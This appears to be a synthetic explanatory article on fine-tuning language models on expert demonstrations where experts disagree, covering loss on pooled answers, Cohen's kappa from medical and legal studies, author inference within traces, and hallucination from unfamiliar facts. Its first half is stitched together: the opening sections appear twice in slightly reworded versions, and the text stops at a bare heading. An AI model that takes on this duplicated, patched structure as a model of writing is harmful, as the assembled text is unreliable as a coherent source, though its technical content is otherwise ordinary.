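# Training language models to imitate expert reasoning where experts disagree

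## What expert demonstrations are and why experts disagree

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a large amount of general writing (pretraining) and then, often, on a much smaller set of answers written for training by people such as physicians working through patient cases or lawyers applying a statute. Each of these answers is a demonstration, and the second round of training is meant to make the model produce similar ones. Many demonstrations contain a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead from the question to the answer. For example, an emergency physician might write that a fast heart rate is weak evidence of a clot in the lung, since fever and dehydration also cause it, and then consider what the blood tests add before naming a diagnosis.

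Imitating experts is difficult because they differ. Suppose 100 experts write up the same case, and 50 conclude A, 30 conclude B and 20 conclude C. Two of them chosen at random would share a conclusion only 37% of the time. Some of the 50 reach A through different reasoning, some of the 100 have made a mistake, and no two write alike. A dataset that pools their work contains all these differences, usually without labels showing which ones matter.

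### How demonstrations enter training

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that follows instructions, is an early and influential case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people write demonstrations of the desired behaviour, the model trains on them, and a later stage refines the result using people's preferences between outputs. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), an analysis of the system, reports that OpenAI hired 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI and used 13,000 prompts.

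Demonstrations in specialist fields need to be written by specialists. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had practising clinicians each write a scenario from their own specialty and draft the ideal answer for a small set of test cases. A second clinician then reviewed the scoring criteria based on that answer. The cases were for testing models rather than training them, but writing a training demonstration involves much the same work.

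Most items get only one author, mostly because of the labour involved. If 40 people split 13,000 prompts evenly, each answers 325, and a second independent answer to every prompt would double that. Specialists are even scarcer and cost more. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports that many legal studies also use a single annotator or give no agreement figures. In the case of the 100 experts, a real dataset would probably hold one write-up, with a 0.5 chance of concluding A, 0.3 of concluding B and 0.2 of concluding C. A reader would see a confident answer and no sign of a dispute. The split would only show up across many similar cases with different authors.

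Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the step that turns these texts into changes in the model. Software cuts each demonstration into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the model receives the question plus everything the expert had written up to that point, and it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the expert actually wrote:

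loss = −ln p(expert's next token | question and text so far)

If the model gives that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over the tokens.

That formula does not depend on whether the expert was right. A demonstration that ends in a wrong diagnosis changes the parameters in the same way as one that ends in the correct diagnosis, and each token of phrasing counts as much as each token of the conclusion. When all 100 write-ups are in the data, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities for A, B and C roughly match the mixture, which is the average of the experts' answer distributions.

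After training, the model still outputs only probabilities, and software picks a token from them using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Below 1, it favours likelier tokens more strongly, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying text. A scoring function gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. For InstructGPT, the score came from a reward model, a second network that learned to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. OpenAI said it used human preferences because its goals were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them. Experts can disagree about those preferences too.

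### Five sources of difference

The 50/30/20 split doesn't show why the experts disagreed. Some of the 20 who chose C may have made an error, such as reading a dose in micrograms as milligrams. A fair test for this kind of error is whether the expert would withdraw the answer once a colleague pointed out the mistake. The 30 who chose B may have had last month's discharge letter, which nobody sent to the others. In that case, each group may have reasoned well from the information it had.

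The 50 who agree also differ in method and style. Half of them may have ruled out a clot with a risk score and a blood test, and the other half with a scan. One physician may write four terse lines where another writes two pages with headings, even though the medical content is the same.

The remaining disagreements are over contested questions, where competent people disagree even though they have the same information and make no errors in reasoning. For example, two surgeons may disagree about whether to operate on a frail patient because one gives more weight to the risk of death during surgery and the other to the risk of slow decline without it. More test results would not resolve their disagreement.

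How to handle a disagreement depends on which of these causes produced it. Errors should be removed from the training data, because SFT will otherwise teach the model to repeat them. When experts had unequal information, the prompt should include what some of them lacked. With the discharge letter in the prompt, B may be the right answer for everyone. Without it, the model learns to assert B based on evidence that isn't in the prompt. Valid methods that reach the same answer can both stay. Differences in style are largely up to whoever builds the dataset, as long as nobody assumes the longer write-up is better.

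A contested question needs more care. Suppose the developers take a majority vote, or here a plurality, and train only on A. If B and C were slips, removing them is sensible. But if the question is contested, the model will learn to present as settled a conclusion that half of the experts reject. Developers who keep B and C to preserve a diversity of views may also be making a mistake, because the disagreement may come from an error such as confusing micrograms with milligrams.

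The five sources are a simplification, and they overlap in practice. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* follows earlier legal research in dividing disagreement by whether it comes from the annotators, their guidelines or the concepts themselves. Two experts who read a guideline differently can appear to disagree about the case.

### How much experts differ

Nearly all measurements of expert disagreement come from experts scoring or judging something rather than writing full demonstrations. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from real emergency-room records. It includes 194 cases, each with three to five candidate diagnoses. Evidence such as a laboratory result or a scan arrives piece by piece, and at each step a physician scores how far it raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Two attending physicians scored the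 steps independently and gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. A third settled their disagreements.

An exact match on a five-point scale is a strict standard, since +1 against +2 counts as a miss. The two physicians' judgements on the final diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.766, where 1 would mean an identical order. So they largely agreed on which diagnoses were likelier, and differed more on how much a given finding should count. Mehandru and colleagues cite a similar figure, 54% exact agreement, from a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which physicians scored lists of possible diagnoses for emergency patients. Script concordance tests, the older exam format behind these questions, normally use a large panel of physicians. Mehandru's team used only three because of the expertise and labour involved, and the 52.6% figure comes from just one pair of them, so it doesn't measure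 agreement across the profession.

Raw percentages have another weakness, which is that some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each answered at random while keeping their own overall rate of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

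In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legally trained members of the team judged whether a passage from a French court decision applies a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. Across 1,015 pairs of passage and article, both answered yes on 425 and both answered no on 251, so they agreed on 676, or 66.6%. The first annotator answered yes on 50% of the pairs and the second on 67%. By chance they would both answer yes about 34% of the time and both answer no about 16%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.33. This counts as fair agreement on the customary Landis and Koch scale, which is reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus of annotated US case law. On that scale, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect.

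The team deliberately chose hard passages, keeping only pairs that o3, an OpenAI model, had flagged as a match. The 66.6% figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday legal work. The same two annotators agreed on 98 of 100 control pairs that o3 had rejected.

When annotators give nearly every item the same rating, kappa can be low even if they rarely disagree. On the 100 control pairs, the first annotator answered no every time and the second answered no 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the pairs, but chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal issues from court judgments. On one quality, their ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale.

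A third expert settled the 339 pairs on which the French annotators disagreed, and answered no on 92.6% of them. In 43.4% of the disputes, the third expert judged that the passage merely described facts or a party's claims. The second annotator, who answered yes more often, may have been making a consistent mistake. Alternatively, the line between stating facts and applying law may be blurred, and the two annotators may have drawn it in different places. Floro and colleagues lean towards the latter explanation, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where its application is uncertain. The counts are consistent with both explanations, so somebody who knows the law has to read the passages to determine which disputes are errors.

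*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports physicians' agreement on separate steps of reasoning. Three senior physicians graded one model's answers to 159 cases built from real laboratory reports, with 1,296 met-or-not-met judgements in all. The researchers compared each physician's judgements with those of the other two, and a fourth physician broke the tie where those two disagreed. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.81 overall. Individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for matching evidence (recognising the pattern in the results and naming guidance that covers it) and from 0.48 to 0.69 for applying evidence (deciding whether the guidance fits the patient and what follows from it).

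Doctors plausibly agree more readily on which guideline is relevant than on what it implies for a particular patient. The evidence is weak, though, because the two ranges overlap, there were only three physicians, and so few answers met the matching criteria that the first range is imprecise. The physicians were also grading a fixed answer against a fixed criterion. If they had written their own answers, they would have had to choose what to mention, so I expect figures like these to understate how much written demonstrations differ.

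## What expert demonstrations are and why experts disagree

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of general writing (pretraining), and then often on a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are worked answers written for this purpose by people such as physicians working through patient cases or lawyers applying a statute. This second round of training aims to make the model produce similar answers. Many demonstrations include a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead from the question to the answer. For example, an emergency physician might write that a fast heart rate is weak evidence of a clot in the lung because fever and dehydration also cause it, then consider what the blood tests add, and only then name a diagnosis.

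Imitating experts is difficult because they differ. If 100 experts write up the same case, 50 might conclude A, 30 B and 20 C. Two of them picked at random would then share a conclusion only 37% of the time. Some of the 50 would reach A by different reasoning, some of the 100 would have made mistakes, and no two would write alike. A dataset that pools their work contains all these differences, usually without labels showing which ones matter.

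### How demonstrations enter training

An early and influential case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour and OpenAI trained the model on them, then refined it using people's preferences between outputs. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), an analysis of the system, OpenAI hired 40 labellers through the platforms Upwork and Scale AI and used 13,000 prompts.

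Demonstrations in specialist fields need specialist writers. For a small set of test cases in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had practising clinicians write scenarios from their own specialties and draft the ideal answer to each. A second clinician then reviewed the scoring criteria based on that answer. These cases were for testing models rather than training them, but writing a training demonstration is much the same work.

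Most items get only one author, mainly because of the labour involved. If 40 people split 13,000 prompts evenly, each answers 325, and a second independent answer to every prompt would double that. Specialists are scarcer and cost more. Many studies in legal research also use a single annotator or report no agreement figures, according to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025). In the case of the 100 experts, then, a real dataset would probably contain one write-up. The chance that it concluded A would be 0.5, with 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and a reader would see a confident answer with no sign of a dispute. The disagreement would show up only across many similar cases with different authors.

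Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the step that turns these texts into changes in the model. Software cuts each demonstration into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the model receives the question plus everything the expert had written up to that point, and it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the expert actually wrote:

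loss = −ln p(expert's next token | question and text so far)

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Training averages the loss over the tokens and adjusts the model's parameters step by step to lower the average.

That formula doesn't account for whether the expert was right. A demonstration that ends in a wrong diagnosis affects the parameters in the same way as one that ends in the correct diagnosis, and each token of phrasing counts as much as each token of the conclusion. When all 100 write-ups are in the data, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities for A, B and C are close to the mixture, which is the average of the experts' answer distributions.

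After training, the model still outputs only probabilities, and software picks a token from them using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Below 1, it favours the most likely tokens, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying text, a scoring function gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. For InstructGPT, the score came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. OpenAI said it used human preferences because the problems it wanted to solve were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them. Experts can disagree about those preferences too.

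### Five sources of difference

The split of 50, 30 and 20 doesn't explain why the experts disagreed. Some of the 20 who chose C may have misread a dose in micrograms as milligrams. That is an error, and a fair test for one is whether the expert would withdraw the answer once a colleague pointed out the mistake. The 30 who chose B may have had last month's discharge letter, which the others never received. In that case the groups had different information, and each may have reasoned well from what it had.

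The 50 physicians who agree also differ in method and style. Half of them may have ruled out a clot with a risk score and a blood test, and the other half with a scan. One physician may write four short lines where another writes two pages with headings, even though the medicine is the same.

Some questions are contested, meaning that competent experts disagree about them even when they have the same information and make no reasoning errors. For example, two surgeons may disagree about whether to operate on a frail patient. One gives more weight to the risk of dying in surgery and the other to the risk of slow decline without it, and no further test result will settle the disagreement.

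How to handle a disagreement depends on which of these causes produced it. Dataset builders should remove errors, because SFT will otherwise teach them to the model. If the experts had unequal information, the prompt should include what some of them were missing. With the discharge letter in the prompt, B may turn out to be the right answer for everyone. Without it, the model learns to assert B on evidence that it cannot see. Valid methods that reach the same answer can both stay. Style is largely up to whoever builds the dataset, as long as nobody mistakes the longer write-up for the better one.

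A contested question needs more care than a disagreement caused by slips. Suppose the developers take a vote and train only on the winner, A. That is sensible if B and C were slips, but if the question is contested, they have trained the model to state as settled a conclusion that half of the experts reject. Developers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If they keep B and C to respect a diversity of views, they may be preserving a confusion between micrograms and milligrams.

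The five sources are a simplification, and they overlap in practice. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* repeats a distinction from earlier legal research between disagreement that comes from the annotators, from their guidelines and from the concepts themselves. Two experts who read a guideline differently can look as if they disagree about the case.

### How much experts differ

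Nearly all measurements of expert disagreement come from experts scoring or judging something rather than writing full demonstrations. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from real emergency-room records. It includes 194 cases, each with three to five candidate diagnoses. Physicians see evidence, such as a laboratory result or a scan, one piece at a time and score how much each piece raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Two attending physicians scored the steps independently, giving exactly the same score 52.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements.

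An exact match on a five-point scale is a strict standard, since +1 against +2 counts as a miss. The two physicians' judgements on the final diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.766, where 1 would mean an identical order. So they largely agreed on which diagnoses were likelier, and differed more on how much a given finding should count. Mehandru and colleagues cite a similar figure, 54% exact agreement, from a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which physicians scored lists of possible diagnoses for emergency patients. Script concordance tests, the older exam format behind these questions, normally use a large panel of physicians. The ER-Reason team used only three because of the expertise and labour involved, so 52.6% measures agreement within one small group of doctors, not across the profession.

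Raw percentages have another weakness, which is that some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would give the same answer if each answered at random but kept their own overall rate of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

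For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legally trained members of the team judged whether passages from French court decisions applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. They agreed on 676 of 1,015 pairs of passage and article (66.6%), both answering yes on 425 and no on 251. The first annotator answered yes on 50% of the pairs and the second on 67%. By chance they would both answer yes about 34% of the time and both no about 16%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.33. This is fair agreement on the customary scale of Landis and Koch, as reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus of annotated US case law. On that scale, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and above that almost perfect.

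The team deliberately chose hard passages. They kept only pairs that o3, an OpenAI model, had flagged as a match, so 66.6% is not an estimate for everyday legal work. The same two annotators agreed on 98 of 100 control pairs that o3 had rejected.

The control pairs also show that kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree, if nearly all their answers are the same. The first annotator answered no on all 100 pairs and the second on 98, so they agreed on 98%. The agreement expected by chance is also 98%, which makes kappa exactly zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal issues from court judgments. On one quality, they gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly every rating was a 4 or a 5.

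A third expert settled the 339 pairs on which the French annotators disagreed, and answered no on 92.6% of them. In 43.4% of the disputes, the third expert judged that the passage merely described facts or a party's claims. The second annotator, who answered yes more often, may have been making a consistent mistake, or the line between stating facts and applying law may be blurred and the two annotators drew it in different places. Floro and colleagues lean towards the blurred line, and borrow from the legal philosopher Hart the idea that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where its application is uncertain. The counts are consistent with both explanations, so somebody who knows the law has to read the passages to say which disputes are errors.

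In medicine, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for separate steps of reasoning. Three senior physicians graded one model's answers to 159 cases built from real laboratory reports, marking 1,296 criteria as met or not met. The team compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician broke the tie where those two disagreed. Kappa averaged 0.81 overall. Individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for matching evidence (recognising the pattern in the results and naming guidance that covers it) and from 0.48 to 0.69 for applying evidence (deciding whether the rule fits this patient and what follows from it).

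Physicians may agree more readily on which guideline is relevant than on what it implies for a particular patient. The evidence for this is weak because the two ranges overlap, only three physicians took part, and so few answers met the matching criteria that the figures for that step are imprecise. The physicians were also grading a fixed answer against a fixed criterion. If they had written their own answers, they would have had to choose what to mention, so figures like these probably understate how much written demonstrations vary.

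In a much larger experiment on peer review, the organisers of NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%, which puts kappa at about 0.34. Roughly half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. In a companion survey, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time. Co-authors presumably know their joint work about equally well, so unequal information can hardly be the main reason they disagree, and the merit of a paper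 looks like a contested question.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives some direct evidence on why physicians disagree. It analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which limits how well anyone can grade a model against them. For a subset, a separate panel process had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in each question. Physicians split on 28.0% of these cases when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

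So physicians seem to disagree more when a question leaves out information than when the medicine itself is unsettled. This differs slightly from unequal information, since both graders read the same incomplete question and perhaps filled the gap with different assumptions. Contested questions can still be a problem, because graders can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty while disagreeing about what they would do themselves. Criteria about hedging showed the least disagreement of any group.

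Most of the variation remains unexplained. The uncertainty labels account for about 3% of it. Differences in how harshly individual physicians grade also explain little, since the physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. An expert who writes up a borderline case twice may well supply two conflicting demonstrations.

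## What a model learns from pooled experts

The cross-entropy loss over pooled demonstrations is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture, or average, of the experts' answer distributions.

### The average of the experts

The notation here follows Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. There are k experts, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). An expert who never wavers has a probability of 1 on a single answer. For each training question, one expert picked uniformly at random supplies the answer. The chance that the answer is y is then

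f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

where the sum runs over the experts. For the 100 experts, f gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Let q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to y. Each demonstration of y costs the model −ln q(y|x), and y turns up with frequency f(y|x), so the average loss on the question is

L(q) = −Σ f(y|x) ln q(y|x)

with the sum now over the possible answers. To find the q with the lowest loss, compare any q with f itself:

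L(q) − L(f) = −Σ f(y|x) ln [q(y|x) / f(y|x)]

For every positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only at z = 1. Putting q/f in place of z gives

L(q) − L(f) ≥ −Σ [q(y|x) − f(y|x)] = 0

because the probabilities in q and in f both add up to 1. So no model can have a lower average loss than one that reproduces f, and every other model has a higher one. In the example, a model at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03. Giving each conclusion a third raises it to 1.10, and backing A at 0.8 with 0.1 on each of the others raises it to 1.26. A model that put everything on A would have an infinite loss as soon as one expert wrote B.

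A hundred experts with firm opinions, half of them favoring A, produce the same average f as a hundred undecided experts who would each say A half the time. A model trained only on their final answers cannot distinguish the two groups.

The derivation also covers long write-ups. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the token losses add up to the loss on the whole write-up, treated as a single answer y.

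The expectation that a model will reproduce the experts' split assumes plenty of data for every question. When each case has only one write-up, a model trained for long enough can lower its training loss further by memorising the write-ups. It then reproduces the split on new cases only if it generalises across similar cases.

### Why the average cannot beat the best expert

Suppose that each answer earns a reward, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. An expert's average reward R is the sum of the rewards weighted by how often the expert gives each answer. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore averages their rewards:

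R(f) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ the highest R(f_i)

If three experts are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, a model that reproduces their average is right 70% of the time. Adding a fourth expert who is right 50% of the time lowers that to 65%. This illustrates Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues.

The result depends on the assumptions that all the experts face the same distribution of questions, that every question has some chance of appearing in the training data, and that each expert is equally likely to answer it. It also assumes unlimited data and training that can fit any function. The model must answer at a temperature of 1, because a lower temperature can make it outperform every expert.

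*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), supports the result with a controlled experiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on simulated experts' paragraphs about invented people and places. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and was wrong about the rest. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that share.

The least realistic assumption is that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, since lawyers mostly answer questions about law. Abreu and colleagues replace the equal weight 1/k with g(i|x), the probability that a demonstration for question x comes from expert i. For two experts a and b, they prove that the model can beat both only if

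E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is a's expected reward on question x and E is the average over test questions. In other words, whoever is better at a question must also tend to be the one who answers it.

That condition is necessary but not always sufficient. The model's reward is the average of the two experts' rewards plus half of this expectation, so the model beats the better expert only if the expectation exceeds the gap between the two experts' overall scores.

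A cardiologist and a neurologist might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of heart and brain cases, each would score 70%. A model trained on their demonstrations and sampled at a temperature of 1 would also score 70% if each expert wrote half the demonstrations in each field. If each instead wrote 80% of the demonstrations in their own field, the model would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, with no other change to the training. Whoever assigns cases to the experts therefore has some control over how good the model can get, and gives up this gain by assigning cases according to who is free.

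### Each token is a clue to the author

A reasoning trace runs to hundreds of tokens, and the model does not give all experts equal weight at each one. The text so far makes some experts likelier authors than others, and the next token depends on who they are:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(expert i | text so far) × f_i(next token | text so far)

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the same relation for anything about a writer that the model cannot observe, including intentions and emotional state. Training fits the left-hand side directly, and the model does not compute the sum explicitly. But a model that fits the left-hand side well has to behave as if it were inferring the author.

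Suppose that 90% of the 50 A-experts open with the phrase "The priority here is to exclude a clot", and only 20% of the other 50 do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after that opening is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

So one sentence raises the probability of A from 50% to about 82% before the trace covers any evidence. If the B-experts and C-experts use the phrase equally often, B falls from 30% to 11% and C from 20% to 7%. When the phrase is missing, A falls from 50% to 11%.

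The phrase could be unrelated to the patient, such as a habit that people pick up at one teaching hospital. Weak clues also add up. Ten small habits of spelling or layout, each only 1.2 times as common among the A-experts, would together raise the probability of A to 86% if they occur independently of one another within each group.

Over many samples, the model still concludes A half the time. It opens with the phrase in 55% of traces and concludes A in 82% of those and 11% of the rest. But within a single trace, the model can settle on a conclusion very early and for a poor reason. An A-expert's training produced both the phrase and the conclusion. In the model, a random draw produces the phrase, which then makes the conclusion likely. The argument that follows may be a good example of how A-experts reason, but the model did not choose A over B by weighing the evidence, and a reader who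 sees only that trace cannot know this.

Developers can use the same inference deliberately by naming an expert or a school of thought in the prompt. It can also happen by accident, since a question phrased in one school's vocabulary may tilt the answer towards that school.

If the model fitted the data perfectly, its traces would be as consistent as the experts' own. Real models fit imperfectly, and write-ups from different schools share a lot of text. Nearly all of them, for example, list the laboratory results in much the same words. If the model gives too little weight to what came before a shared passage, its probabilities for the schools drift back towards 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it may write the next sentence as another school would. That sentence then makes the model more likely to continue with the other school's reasoning. The trace might rule out a clot in its second paragraph, treat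 the clot as an open question in its fourth, and conclude B.

Switching between experts' reasoning partway through a trace can cause errors even when the experts agree on the answer. For example, a model might start to rule out a clot with a risk score, then slip into the wording of experts who reached the same conclusion using a scan, and report the result of a scan that nobody ordered.

Small error rates matter in long traces. If each sentence carries a 1% chance of an unwarranted switch between schools, 33% of 40-sentence traces contain at least one. The 1% is an illustration, and finding the true rate would require checking real traces. Recovering from a switch is also difficult because few experts mix the schools this way, so the training data contain few examples of how to continue such a text.

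### Information that the text leaves out

When experts act on information that is missing from the prompt, such as the discharge letter behind conclusion B, the model learns to assert B without grounds. Writing out the reasoning can make this worse. The experts who concluded B mention a recent hospital admission in their write-ups, so the model may invent one too, and if it does, it will almost certainly conclude B.

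Ortega and colleagues isolate the problem in a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew. When the model plays, it opens each box with probability 0.5, which is reasonable. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the opened box held the prize in every record, but the correct probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about something it has never observed.

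The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as causal interventions. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because the prize's location caused that choice. The model's own choice should not change the probability of any location, since it was not caused by where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. When an imitator treated its own pulls as if the expert had made them, it settled on the wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. In one of these it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won only 5 times. This imitator counts each of its own pulls as 6-to-1 evidence that the arm is the best one and a loss as only 3-to-1 evidence against, so even a losing pull makes the arm look better. When the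 imitator instead treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure how often the error occurs, but the arithmetic holds in general.

Collecting more demonstrations or training a larger model does not remove this bias. According to Ortega and colleagues, removing it requires an expert to follow the model's own attempts and indicate at each step what they would have done. Finished write-ups can't provide that, because they record the expert's steps rather than the model's. The bias is negligible when the prompt reveals most of what the expert knew. It also matters little for a purely contested question. If the two surgeons who disagree about a frail patient have the same facts, a model that commits to one surgeon's view assumes nothing false about the patient.

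### Knowledge that the model lacks

Experts also draw on general knowledge that the model may not have acquired in pretraining, such as a rare side effect or the result of a small trial. Without that knowledge, the model can't derive the answer, even if the prompt is complete and the demonstration is correct.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't connect a question to its answer during SFT, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a blind guess, which is the average of the answers in all the unfamiliar training examples. This is the mixture again, but averaged across questions as well as experts.

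They tested this on Meta's Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model's predictions came to that split. When those answers were spread evenly in another version, its predictions approached an even spread.

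A second test used trivia questions. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the replies no longer varied with familiarity. The effect therefore depends on which questions carry the label. Expert write-ups nearly always end in a definite conclusion, so by the same reasoning, a model trained on many cases beyond its knowledge will learn to produce definite conclusions in cases it can't work out.

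Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that their tendency to give false answers rises linearly as they learn them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt that experiment with 8,000 facts the model knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

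When SFT on new facts makes a model forget old ones, the cause seems to be mainly interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues compared invented facts about plausible names, such as a city called Bergadena, with invented facts about random strings of characters. The plausible names caused forgetting that grew sharply with their number, while the random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Another explanation is that SFT rewards an answer every time and so trains the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer, but if that were the main cause, both kinds of facts should have done similar damage.

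The two accounts are compatible because they concern different questions. Kaplan and colleagues count errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, while Kang and colleagues look at questions it could never answer. A dataset of specialist write-ups probably carries both risks, and both probably grow as the gap between the specialists' knowledge and the model's widens.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect of keeping training answers within the model's knowledge. They split each answer in 3,468 crowd-written conversations into separate claims, then asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been fine-tuned, five questions about each factual claim. If the model could not recall a claim consistently, another model rewrote the answer without it. This removed about 12% of all claims.

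Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers raised the share of supported claims in short biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. Much of this increase came from the model saying less. It refused to write biographies for 252 of 500 people, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made things up, so they were mostly justified. Still, developers can't teach a model the specialists' knowledge by deleting that knowledge from the demonstrations.

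### When several answers are correct

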